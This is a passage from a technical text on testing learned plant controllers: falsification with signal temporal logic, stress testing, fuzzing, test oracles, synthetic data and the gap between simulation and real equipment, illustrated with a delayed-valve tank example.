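Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. For the tank, the requirement over a five-minute test is

always, from 0 to 300 s: h ≤ 3.0

STL gives each run a robustness value as well as a pass or a fail. The value is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't, and its size shows by how much. A few rules are enough to calculate it for most requirements.

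| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| The level is at or below 3.0 m now | 3.0 − h |
| A and B both hold | The smaller of the two values |
| A does not hold | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A always holds during a period | The smallest value of A in that period |
| A holds at some time during a period | The largest value of A in that period |

For the tank, the robustness value is therefore the smallest headroom during the run. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' car example, full throttle for the first three control points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness value of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 and a robustness value of about −0.2.

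When a requirement combines variables with different units, the search can ignore one of them. Suppose a vessel must keep its level below 3.0 m and its pressure below 500,000 pascals. If the margins are 0.42 m and 20,000 pascals, the search works only on the level because 0.42 is the smaller number, even if the pressure is much easier to push over its limit. Dividing each margin by the normal range of its variable usually helps. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe ForeSee, a tool that avoids the comparison by searching on one part of the requirement at a time.

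### Finding the tank's overflow

One example is the tank with the 60 s delay and the learned controller u = 0.02(h − 1.5). The level starts at 2.0 m, and the inflow, the outflow and the six commands still on their way to the valve are all 0.01. The generator changes one number, the inflow from the start of the test onwards.

| Inflow (m³/s) | Highest level (m) | Robustness value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
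| 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Pass |
| 0.02 | 2.58 | 0.42 | Pass |
| 0.03 | 3.16 | −0.16 | Fail |

At an inflow of 0.03, the level rises by 10 cm per step for the first 70 s, because the valve is still carrying out old commands. It passes 3.0 m just after 110 s and peaks at 3.16 m about a minute later. The prompt tank never overflows under the same controller.

The first two runs both pass, but the robustness value falls by 0.58 when the inflow rises by 0.01, which pass/fail verdicts alone would not show. If that trend continues, the value reaches zero at an inflow of about 0.027, so the search tries 0.03 and finds the overflow on its third run. Random sampling between 0.01 and 0.03 would hit a failing inflow about once in seven runs.

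Random sampling becomes less efficient as the number of test parameters grows. If the inflow can take a different value in each minute of a three-minute test, only a few random runs in a hundred overflow the tank. The next table shows the results of a search that tries only the lowest inflow (0.01) and the highest (0.03).

| Inflow in minutes 1, 2 and 3 | Highest level (m) | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
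| Low, low, low | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| High in any one minute | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| High, low, high | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| High, high, low, or low, high, high | 3.05 | −0.05 |
| High, high, high | 3.16 | −0.16 |

Hill climbing, a simple search method, raises the inflow during one minute, keeps that change because the value falls from 1.00 to 0.40, and then tries the other minutes in turn. It finds an overflow within a few runs. In a larger plant, the search may get stuck at a point where the value is still positive but every small change raises it. Practical tools therefore restart from new points or accept some changes that raise the value.

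### How the search methods compare

Researchers compare falsification tools every year in ARCH-COMP, which also tests proof tools. Eight tools took part in the 2026 edition, described by Khandait and colleagues. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. An independent program re-checked many of the failing inputs.

Some tools replace the slow simulator with a fast approximation, called a surrogate. ARIsTEO, built for models that take hours to simulate, searches for failures on the surrogate, checks any it finds on the original model, and improves the surrogate if the failure does not occur there. This approach suits process plants, whose simulators can be slow. FlexiFal fits a decision tree that predicts the robustness value, then follows its branches towards the lowest prediction. Bayesian optimisation, one of the methods in Ψ-TaLiRo, fits a statistical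 model that predicts the value and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, then tests inputs where a low value is likely or the uncertainty is high.

CRLFal, a new entrant, uses reinforcement learning to train a network that chooses the next piece of the input while the simulation is running. At every step, a monitor calculates how much the latest behaviour contributed to breaking the requirement, and the network receives that figure as a reward instead of one score at the end of the run.

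GLLMPro, which is also new, uses a large language model to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the signal names and the results so far. The table shows how many of ten trials found a failure and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful trials.

| Requirement | Random | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
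| Car stays in third gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 (1.5) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.7) |
| Car stays below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays low | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| Magnet with a neural-network controller settles | 10 (277) | 10 (76) | No result | 10 (158) |

Random sampling is hard to beat when failures are common, as with the gear requirement, but it found no failures in 15,000 simulations testing the speed requirement. Ψ-TaLiRo shares one budget between all the requirements on a system, so its figures are not strictly comparable with those of the other tools. Khandait and colleagues decline to say which tool is best. CRLFal's strong results come from the car transmission and a line of five cars, neither of which has a learned controller.

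The language model probably succeeds on the speed requirement because it can infer a failing test from the signal names. A car exceeds a speed limit at full throttle with no braking, and the model can propose this from the names "throttle" and "brake" before it sees any data. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that their tool typically needed only one simulation on six requirements, and needed fewer simulations than established tools on 14 of 21. The benchmarks have been public for years, so they may also have been in the model's training data. Signal names like "FV-204" in a plant simulator would give the model much less information, unless engineers added descriptions.

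The tool ATheNA lets engineers supply such knowledge by combining the robustness value with a second score that an engineer writes for each requirement. For the speed limit, this score rewards a high throttle for the first 17 s. A process engineer could similarly reward a sudden rise in feed just after a valve has closed.

Some methods do not suit plants that constantly switch between modes, such as batch plants and plants with on-off valves. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports results only for the magnet, because no other system in the 2024 competition had both several requirements and smooth behaviour throughout.

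### Looking for the likeliest failure

Falsification prefers the most severe failure, which may be extremely rare. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most probable failure instead. It needs a probability for each disturbance and solves

maximise log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ), over runs that break the requirement

where x₁ to xₙ are the disturbances at each step. A reinforcement-learning agent or a tree search usually chooses them one at a time. The agent receives the log-probability of each disturbance as its reward, and a penalty if the run ends without a failure. The penalty is smaller for a near miss, which guides the agent towards failures before it has found one.

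Suppose the tank's inflow is high in 1% of minutes and low in the rest, with each minute independent of the others. The probability of three high minutes in a row is one in a million. The probability of two high minutes and a low one, in a given order, is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about one in 10,000. Falsification favours the first case because its robustness value is lower (−0.16 against −0.05), but adaptive stress testing returns the second because it is 99 times as likely. An operator with time to fix only one problem would usually want to know about the more likely failure, unless the rarer one is much more harmful.

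Plants often have years of recorded disturbances from which to estimate these probabilities. However, these records contain the least data on the rarest events, whose probabilities have the largest effect on the result.

### Estimating how often failures occur

Neither search says how often the tank will overflow. Random tests can answer that in principle, but with a failure rate of one in 5,000 an engineer would need about 500,000 runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. Importance sampling reduces the number by making the dangerous disturbances more common in the tests and then correcting for it. The estimated failure probability is

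P ≈ (1/N) × the sum, over all failing runs, of p(x)/q(x)

N is the total number of runs, p(x) is the probability of the disturbance x in the plant, and q(x) is its probability in the tests.

For the tank, let the tests choose a high inflow in half of all minutes. Each of the eight patterns then has a probability of 1/8. A failing run with two high minutes gets a weight of 0.000099 ÷ 0.125 = 0.000792, and a run with three gets 0.000008. In 1,000 tests, an engineer might see 250 failures of the first kind and 125 of the second. The estimate is

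(250 × 0.000792 + 125 × 0.000008) ÷ 1,000 = 0.000199

or about one overflow in 5,000 three-minute runs. Around 300 tests are enough for a standard error of 10%. With only eight patterns an engineer could add up the probabilities directly, but importance sampling also works when the patterns are far too numerous to list.

If q never produces some kind of failure, the estimate omits it without warning. The estimate can also be wrong if p doesn't match the real plant, and more simulations would not reveal this error. For example, high inflows in a real plant tend to last. If high minutes still make up 1% of the total but half of them are followed by another, the true rate is 0.75%, nearly 40 times the estimate.

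### Fuzzing learned policies

Fuzzing began as a way to test ordinary software by feeding it many altered inputs. To fuzz a learned policy, a tool picks one of a set of starting conditions, alters it slightly, runs the policy and checks for a failure. It keeps the altered conditions that look promising and alters them again. Many fuzzers need only a rule for recognising a failure, not an STL requirement.

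Search methods differ in how they choose promising tests to build on. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a test if it takes the system into states that earlier tests did not reach. For a tank controller, an engineer could divide level and inflow into bands and keep every run that visits a new combination, even if the run comes no closer to a failure than earlier ones. This prevents the search from concentrating on a small set of states, but many new combinations are harmless.

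*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on a toy car that must climb a hill, a two-legged walking robot and a driving simulator. MDPFuzz favours starting conditions where a small change has a large effect on the outcome. QDFuzz looks for failures that differ in behaviour. CureFuzz rewards novelty, SeqDivFuzz stops runs early if they resemble previous ones, and G-Model uses a generative model to produce unusual conditions. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times.

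| Method | Failures, walking robot | Failures, driving | Kinds of driving failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing beat four of the five fuzzers on the robot, mainly because it spends no time selecting the next test. Guidance helped more in the driving simulator, where each test has 66 numbers instead of 15. The ranking there is still uncertain, since MDPFuzz's failure count varied between repeats by more than half its average. SeqDivFuzz, which relies on state coverage, found the fewest failures on both tasks. Kang and colleagues used the revised version of MDPFuzz because a replication study they cite found that simpler rules often beat its original coverage measure.

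The fuzzers rarely found failures from the same starting conditions, so running more than one is worthwhile. Random testing should be among them because it needs few resources and provides a baseline.

Engineers often want to retrain a controller on the failures they find. Kang and colleagues did this with the walking robot and then fuzzed it again. After the robot was retrained on QDFuzz's failures, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer failures, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more. The robot did better against all six methods only when it was retrained on SeqDivFuzz's failures. An engineer who checks a retrained controller only with the generator that supplied the training cases may therefore wrongly conclude that the controller has improved in general.

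None of the three tasks is a process plant, and their failures mostly depend on the starting conditions. A plant's failures often depend on disturbances that occur later, so a plant fuzzer should also vary the timing and size of disturbances.

### Falsification of industrial controllers

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to process control, though it is now several years old. The team used reinforcement learning to train controllers for nine simulated systems, including a chemical reactor, a steam condenser, a water tank and a wind turbine, and compared them with the conventional controllers supplied with the models. They then ran four search algorithms from two established tools, with 30 trials each and about 300 simulations per trial. The table gives the number of trials that found a failure, as a range across the four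 algorithms.

| System | Conventional controller | Learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 28 to 30 | 0 (all three) |
| Steam condenser | 30 | 0 (all three) |
| Water tank | 30 | 0 (both) |
| Wind turbine | 0 to 30 | 0 (both) |
| Lane keeping | 24 to 30 | 0 for one, 28 to 30 for three |
| Automatic parking | 0 | 30 (both) |
| Rocket landing | 9 to 20 | 30 (one controller) |

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification tools are not effective enough on learned controllers. The results for an engine's fuel control support this conclusion, since one algorithm found violations in two of the learned controllers in all 30 trials, while two other algorithms never found any in either controller. The wind turbine results also give some support. The turbine's learned controllers did worse than the conventional one on the hard safety requirement in 100 random runs, yet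 no search found a violation. Either the searches missed violations or they used different inputs from the random runs.

For the reactor, condenser and tank, a simpler possible explanation is that the learned controllers meet the requirement. In the random runs, the conventional controllers of the condenser and tank oscillated and overshot, while the learned ones gave steady output. The table doesn't show whether the controllers are good or the search was too weak to find failures.

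Later tools have had mixed success. In the 2026 competition, several tools and random sampling broke the magnet's neural-network controller in all ten trials. But no tool with a reported result for the steam condenser, which is controlled by a recurrent neural network, found a failure. The condenser was already an outlier in 2023, when at most one algorithm could break it, and *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) left it out of its experiments for that reason. The competition lets the steam flow vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, within 0.25% of the midpoint. A real condenser can undergo much larger swings, which the competition does not test.

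In a plant with a safety cage, the learned controller and the cage need to be tested together, because testing the learned controller alone cannot cover the effects of switching between controllers. Song and colleagues also built a reactor controller that switched at random between the conventional controller and a learned one every second, and the searches made it fail in 18 to 30 of 30 trials. A sensible cage would not switch at random, but the result shows how much switching affects behaviour.

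### Deciding what counts as a failure

A test oracle is the rule that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. An overflow is easy to define, but many requirements on a controller need a judgement about timing or tolerance, and the search results depend on that judgement. In one version of the magnet benchmark, random sampling found a failure in each of ten trials, but in only four when the organisers relaxed part of the permitted position error from 3% to 4% of the target.

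Some oracles leave out behaviour that an operator would care about. Song and colleagues' "hard safety" requirement for the water tank checks the level error only from 5 to 6 s, 11 to 12 s and 17 to 18 s. A run would still pass if the level went far from its target between those periods. The reactor's requirement covers only the last five seconds of a 30 s run. Both requirements test whether the controller settles in time, so passing them is weak evidence of safety.

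Other definitions of failure are too broad. In Kang and colleagues' driving tests, a car counts as having crashed if it hits something or fails to reach its destination within 200 steps. A plant engineer should separate these cases, since a slow controller costs money and an unsafe one may injure somebody.

Some tests are impossible to pass. If the delayed tank starts at 2.9 m with six commands of 0.01 already on their way to the valve, no new command can prevent an overflow at full inflow. The failure is not evidence of a fault in the controller, but it may show that the tank needs a larger margin or a faster valve.

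Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, filter out such tests by running several policies on each one. They keep a test only if at least one policy passes, and score its difficulty as

difficulty = number of policies that fail ÷ number of policies

A test that three of five policies fail scores 0.6, and one that all five fail scores zero. The method also groups tests by the behaviour they cause and keeps only the hardest in each group. On four simulated tasks, the selected tests exposed more weaknesses than tests chosen with a single policy. The tests can be reused, so a plant that retrains its controller every few months does not have to restart the search each time.

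Kang and colleagues use a similar check, counting a failure only if a second, more reliable policy passes the same test. Both approaches can discard a real failure when every available policy shares the weakness, and these may be the failures an operator most needs to see. In process control, a plant model allows a better check. An engineer can use it to calculate, as a predictive safety filter does, whether any series of allowed commands would have kept the plant within its limits.

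### Duplicate and unrealistic failures

A long list of failures may describe only one or two faults. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if the starting condition or the path differs, so a tiny change in either can add to the total. When they grouped the driving failures by behaviour, the 291 found by MDPFuzz fell into two groups, while the 157 found by random testing fell into about six. Varied tests can also produce similar failures. On the walking robot, SeqDivFuzz's failures came from eight groups of starting conditions but showed only two kinds of behaviour.

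Grouping failures by how they developed, such as how the level rose and what the valve was doing, helps engineers find the causes. In the tank, every failing inflow pattern fails because of the 60 s delay. After changing the controller to account for that delay, an engineer can rerun the whole list and see which failures remain.

A failure may also depend on a disturbance that cannot happen. A search that varies feed temperature and feed flow independently may combine the highest value of each, even though the upstream heater could never heat that much material to that temperature. Engineers can limit which values the search combines, but limits that are too strict may exclude disturbances that could cause a real accident. It is safer to record a doubtful failure and ask an operator about it than to let the generator discard it.

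Small errors also matter because a search often ends near a boundary. Khandait and colleagues report that the checking program rejected some inputs because a throttle angle just below the 61.2° limit had been rounded up to it in the results file. Another tool, FalCAuN, checked the signals only at intervals, so a full check did not confirm some of the failures it reported. Rerunning each failure in a separate program catches many of these mistakes, but it does not show whether the real equipment would fail in the same way.

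### When the search finds nothing

Whether a search finds an existing failure depends on its method and budget. In the car benchmark, 15,000 random simulations found no violation of the speed requirement, although full throttle violates it. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that a decision-tree method found a violation of a requirement on a conventional fuel controller that most competing tools had missed. In the 2026 results, random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA found no violation of that requirement, while FlexiFal found one in all ten trials.

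Part-X, a method in Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to make a search that finds no failures more informative. It divides the range of possible tests into regions, fits a statistical model to each, and estimates what share of the whole range leads to failure, with 95% confidence bounds. For the fuel controller, it found no failures, and both bounds were zero to the precision given. The failures FlexiFal found show that zero bounds do not guarantee safety. In a test on the line of cars, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found failures in all ten trials. A failing region can be too small to show up in the estimate. The estimated share can also differ from the share of operating time in which the plant would fail, because the plant may spend most of its time in a small part of the range.

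When a controller passes tests drawn at random from real operating conditions, the results can support a statistical claim about its reliability. Passes from a directed search do not support the same claim, because the search looks for failures instead of sampling those conditions at random.

When a search finds no failures, an engineer can check how much to trust it by putting a known fault into the simulator, such as a 60 s valve delay or a sensor that reads 10% low, and running the same search with the same budget. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist. If it finds the fault quickly, the engineer has some reason to trust it on similar faults, but not on kinds that nobody thought to plant.

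## Can synthetic data and simulated tests stand in for the plant?

Synthetic data can replace some of the plant tests a learned controller needs, but a simulated pass is weaker evidence than a simulated failure. In a 2026 experiment with a small rover, 95% of the simulated failures also occurred on the physical robot, but almost half of the tests that passed in simulation failed on the robot. The simulation gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens on the plant. Engineers can measure it by running the same cases in both, and a few dozen pairs are enough to roughly correct a simulated failure rate.

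### Where synthetic data come from

A physics simulator calculates the plant's behaviour from equations, such as the tank equation. It can produce conditions the plant has never been in, but it includes only the effects somebody put into the equations.

Engineers can also fit a model to plant records. The model may then reproduce effects that nobody wrote down, such as fouling, but records made under an existing controller can be misleading. Under the tank rule, the outflow depends entirely on the level, so above 1.5 m two equations fit the records equally well:

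h(next) = h + 5w − 5u

h(next) = 0.9h + 0.15 + 5w

The first is the true tank equation. In the second, the valve has no effect. Both match the records perfectly, but only the first correctly predicts what happens when a new controller shuts the valve at 2.9 m. To find out which is correct, somebody has to move the valve independently of the level for a while.

A generative model learns the patterns in a set of recordings and produces new examples that resemble them. From a year of inflow measurements, it could produce thousands of plausible inflow curves, but a kind of surge that never occurred that year is unlikely to appear among them. Some of the output may also be physically impossible, such as a tank level that rises while more water leaves than enters.

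Altering real data is often the cheapest method. An engineer can add noise to a recording, stretch a disturbance or make a sensor reading drift. This suits tests of an input monitor, which only has to recognise that something is wrong, but not closed-loop tests of a controller, because the controller's actions affect later readings. If the level had really been 20 cm higher than recorded, for example, the controller would have opened the valve further, and the rest of the recording would have been different.

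Replaying only the disturbances avoids this problem. An engineer can feed last year's inflow into the tank equation and let the new controller choose the valve settings. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a similar method for cars, log-replay simulation, which uses recorded traffic situations as test cases for new driving software.

### Training, rare faults and tests

Differences between the simulator and the plant matter least in training, provided that independent tests follow. A controller trained on a poor simulator may waste energy or respond slowly, but tests on the plant can still reveal this before the controller takes over. If the simulator also supplies the tests, its errors affect the test results too.

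Rare faults are the strongest reason to use synthetic data. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (Werner, Arweiler and colleagues, 2026) points out that plant records consist mostly of normal operation, and that the few faults they contain are often poorly documented. Causing faults on purpose is generally unacceptable for safety, legal and economic reasons.

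For this reason, much research on fault detection has relied on the Tennessee Eastman process, a fictitious chemical plant published as a control problem in 1993. Its simulator can produce faults on demand, including a sticking cooling-water valve and a slow drift in the reaction, and the researcher knows exactly when each one began. According to Werner and colleagues, this simulator was until recently the only source of openly available data on chemical processes. A detector trained and tested on those data alone has never processed real sensor readings, so a high score shows only that it can recognise the simulated version of each fault. Researchers have since published recordings from two small distillation plants, and BASF has released data from an industrial process, though with fewer annotations.

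### When one simulator supplies both training and test data

Suppose an engineer trains the tank's controller on a simulator whose valve responds promptly, then tests it on the same simulator. The level never exceeds 3.0 m, so every test passes. With the real valve's 60 s delay, the level reaches 3.16 m. More tests on the simulator would not reveal the problem, because they would all leave out the delay. Keeping some data out of training, the usual guard against false confidence in machine learning, would not reveal it either, because the held-out data come from the same faulty equation.

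A partly correct simulator can be just as misleading. If the tank is at rest at 2.0 m when the inflow jumps to its maximum, the level stays at or below 3.0 m with a delay of 30 s, but peaks at 3.01 m with a delay of 40 s and at 3.08 m with 50 s. An engineer who knew about the delay but estimated it at 30 s would see the controller pass, and might feel safer because the simulator included the delay.

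Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it reinforces any behaviour that scores well, even if that behaviour exploits a mistake in the simulator. If the owner wants a full tank and the simulated valve responds at once, the best-scoring controller will hold the level just under 3.0 m. That controller will depend on an instant valve response, which the real valve does not have.

The test therefore needs information that did not go into the training simulator, such as a measured valve delay, a simulator that another team built from other sources, or plant runs.

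### Domain randomisation

Engineers use domain randomisation to train a controller when they do not know the plant's exact properties. They give each uncertain property a range and draw new values for every training run. For the tank, the delay might vary from 0 to 60 s, the loss of outflow due to scale from 0 to 15%, and the level sensor's error from −2 to 2 cm. The controller has to work acceptably on thousands of slightly different tanks, and the engineers hope that the real one is among them.

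With the longer delays included, training would favour a controller that opens the valve earlier. If the valve starts to open at 1.3 m instead of 1.5 m, the level settles at 1.8 m under the lowest inflow. A jump to the highest inflow then raises it to 2.96 m with the 60 s delay. The drawback, as in the proof that allowed for scale in the valve, is a lower level in normal operation. Training on wider ranges generally leads to more cautious controllers.

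The method depends heavily on the chosen ranges. With delays from 0 to 30 s, the original controller always prevents overflow in the surge test, so it doesn't need to learn to open the valve sooner to pass that test safely. Standard training also maximises the average reward. If only one run in a hundred has a 60 s delay, an overflow in that run hardly changes the average, and the final controller may still fail at that delay. Engineers can reduce this risk by drawing difficult values more often or by scoring the controller on its worst runs.

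Randomizing a simulator's parameters cannot add an effect that is missing from its equations. For example, a distillation simulator that does not model foam will not produce it, however widely its parameters vary. The share of failures across the random tanks is also not a failure rate for the plant, because the real tank has one delay and either overflows in this test or does not. If three of seven simulated delays lead to an overflow, that does not mean the real tank will overflow in three of every seven surges.

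### Checking a simulator against the plant

Validating a simulator means comparing it with measurements that were not used to build it. Data from steady operation are a weak test. With a constant inflow of 0.02, the tank with a delay and the tank without one both settle at 2.5 m, so a simulator that omits the delay would match months of such data perfectly. A better test is to change the valve setting by a small, harmless amount and measure how long the outflow takes to respond.

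Werner and colleagues carried out one of the most extensive comparisons on process equipment. Their plant was a laboratory still with a two-litre vessel and a 1.5 m column, used for 119 experiments with different mixtures, pressures and heating rates, many with deliberate faults. The researchers adjusted their simulator to match a single normal experiment, then used it to predict the others, except for four in which the liquid separated into two layers, which the simulator could not represent.

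The simulator reproduced the main trends in the five experiments the researchers discuss in detail, including three with faults, but not every value. In the calibration run, for example, the simulated temperature at the top of the column made its final rise too early. When the researchers disturbed the pressure, the simulated recovery differed from the real one because the simulator did not include the plant's pressure controller. This error matters for testing a learned controller, because such tests examine recovery under control.

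The dataset contained 71 confirmed faults, and the simulator could reproduce 36 of them. These were mostly faults equivalent to a change in settings, such as less heat or a different pressure. The simulator could not represent foaming, sensor noise or sensor drift. Testing a controller only on the simulated faults would therefore provide no evidence of how it handles a drifting sensor, which can give wrong readings to both the controller and its safety cage.

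The predictions also used two values measured during the run being predicted: the pressure drop and the average reflux ratio (the split between liquid returned to the column and product drawn off). Those values would be unknown for a future run. The study also covered only operation at fixed settings, excluding start-up and shutdown, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the simulator would be when a controller constantly changes those settings.

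### When two simulators disagree

Engineers without plant data can still compare one simulator with another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) does this for a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The researchers built the same scene in two commercial car simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, with a straight road, one car and one person crossing from the right. A search algorithm then looked for dangerous cases and produced 400 in each simulator. The researchers counted a safety violation when the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had not detected the person.

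| Where the search ran | Violations found | Still violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, the situation was still dangerous but the system detected the pedestrian. In 38 cases that were not violations in PreScan, the system missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC. The only consistent finding about the causes was that the system did badly above 72 km/h.

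The study compared neither simulator with a real car, so it cannot show which was right. It does show that a list of failures can depend as much on the simulator as on the system under test, even in a nearly empty scene. In a process plant, two simulators of the same column may use different equations for how vapour and liquid mix, so the same surge could flood the column in one simulation and not in the other.

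Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this advice for software that keeps a car in its lane. The study combined the results of two general-purpose simulators, giving priority to failures on which both agreed. The combined results predicted failures on a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator did alone. But the digital twin was a simulation too, and agreement between simulators is only useful where their errors differ. For example, if two tank simulators both omit the delay, comparing their results won't reveal the omission.

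### From the simulator to the real machine

An early attempt to check whether synthetic tests reveal the same faults as real ones used street images. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, examined a network that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They used a generative model to create a synthetic image from the correct labels of each real image, so they could compare the network's errors on real and synthetic images with the same content.

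For cars and for people, the network's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For whole images the correlation was only 0.40 in one set and 0.46 in another. The researchers also found simple rules that, for most kinds of object, distinguished errors on real images from errors on synthetic ones fairly accurately, so the network was making different mistakes on the two versions even where its scores were similar. The network and the generative model had learned from the same collection of street images, which may have made the synthetic images a more realistic test for this network than images from another source would have been.

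A plant engineer can use the same pairing without images. For each recorded fault, the engineer simulates the same fault, runs the monitor or controller on both versions, and compares the errors one by one. Comparing average scores is not enough, because a monitor that misses five real faults and the simulated versions of five others would score the same on both.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. The rover in the study follows a track using a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. A search algorithm looked for small circular patches of noise that, when added to the images, would make the rover leave the track. The researchers tried 60 of these patches on the physical rover and compared each outcome with two simulator runs, for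 a total of 120 comparisons.

| | Robot left the track | Robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated pass | 28 | 31 |

Nearly all the simulated failures also occurred on the real rover (58 of 61), but the simulator missed a third of the real failures (28 of 86). These missed failures made up almost half of its 59 passes. Disturbances that made the simulated rover fail early also tended to make the real one fail early (correlation 0.62), so the simulator was useful for deciding what to try first on the real rover.

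These percentages do not carry over directly to other machines. The disturbances came from a search for failures, so they were far harsher than normal driving, and the 120 comparisons involve only 60 physical outcomes. The simulated track was also a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. Some of the 28 missed failures may therefore be due to the track and not to the simulator's physics. A simulator of a plant can likewise be accurate and still test easier conditions than the plant will face.

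In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, engineers at the inspection-robot maker ANYbotics gave a more favourable account of their simulator. They said that the failures in simulation matched those they had seen on real robots, and one said that every real failure they could recall had also appeared in simulation. These are impressions rather than counts, and engineers who mainly remember failures may not notice how many simulated passes were wrong.

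*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of robots programmed by AI, finds that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also work on the robot. For one well-known method, the success rate reported on real robots was about half the rate reported in simulation (51.1%), but the two rates come from different sets of tests. The survey also reports that a manufacturer's own simulator exposed errors that code checks had missed in programs for industrial robot arms, such as a suction gripper letting go at the wrong height. These geometric errors depend on dimensions that a simulator can represent exactly.

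Contact and timing are harder to simulate. *EAST* (2026), which injects faults into simulated robot arms, notes that contact forces, sensing, controller timing and the consequences of a failure may differ on real hardware. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has trouble opening a drawer. When engineers rebuild the scene in simulation from a scan and the robot's logs, the simulated robot approaches the drawer in the same way but opens it easily. A sticking valve in a process plant could produce the same mismatch, because friction is hard to see in drawings and easy to leave out of a simulation.

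*Physical AI* also describes two common measures of agreement between simulated and real success rates. The first is their correlation. The second, the mean maximum rank violation, penalises a simulator for ranking two controllers in the wrong order, with a larger penalty when their real success rates differ more. If the simulator ranks controller A above B, but A succeeds in 70% of real runs and B in 90%, the violation is 0.2. Both measures help an engineer choose between controllers, but neither shows that a controller is safe. A simulator that gives failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for controllers that really fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of runs scores perfectly on both measures, yet understates every failure rate by a factor of ten.

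### Correcting simulated results with paired runs

A few real runs can correct an error of that kind. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a method called prediction-powered inference. They run a small number of cases both on the robot and in the simulator, and a large number in the simulator only. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the corrected failure rate is

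simulated failure rate + average over the pairs of (real result − simulated result)

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 simulated runs fail, or 2%. In 50 further runs, carried out both on the plant and in the simulator, the plant fails three times and the simulator once. The estimate is

2% + (3 − 1)/50 = 2% + 4% = 6%

The plant therefore seems to fail three times as often as the simulator. The 50 real runs alone would also have given 6%, because the simulator failed at the same rate in the pairs (1 in 50) as in the other 1,000 runs. The two estimates differ when these rates differ. If the simulator had failed in two of the 50 pairs, the pairs would probably have been harder than average, and the correction would have lowered the estimate to 4%.

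With so few real runs, the estimate is still very uncertain. How uncertain it is depends on whether the simulator failed in the same run as the plant.

| Calculation | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, simulated failure in the same run as a real one | 2.8 points | 0.4% to 12% |
| Corrected, simulated failure in a run that the plant passed | 4.0 points | 0% to 14% |
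| The 50 real runs alone | 3.4 points | 0% to 13% |

If the simulator failed in a run where the real system did not, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the real runs alone. The ranges are rough because the usual approximation is inaccurate with only three failures. An exact calculation from the real runs alone gives a range of about 1% to 17%. An operator could fairly conclude that the simulator's 2% is unproven and probably too low, but not that the true rate is close to 6%.

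Running more simulations hardly helps. In the first row of the table, increasing the simulated runs from 1,000 to a million would lower the standard error only from 2.83 to 2.80 points, while increasing the pairs from 50 to 200 would halve it. Badithela and colleagues also found in their experiments that the range stopped narrowing once most of the uncertainty came from the pairs.

Luo and colleagues use a related method that gives the simulated results a weight. A simulator that follows the plant closely gets a high weight, and a useless one gets a weight of zero. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

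(variance of one real result ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

where n is the number of pairs, k is the number of extra simulated runs, and ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. The table applies this to 50 pairs and 1,000 simulated runs.

| Correlation | Real runs that would be equally informative |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 94 |
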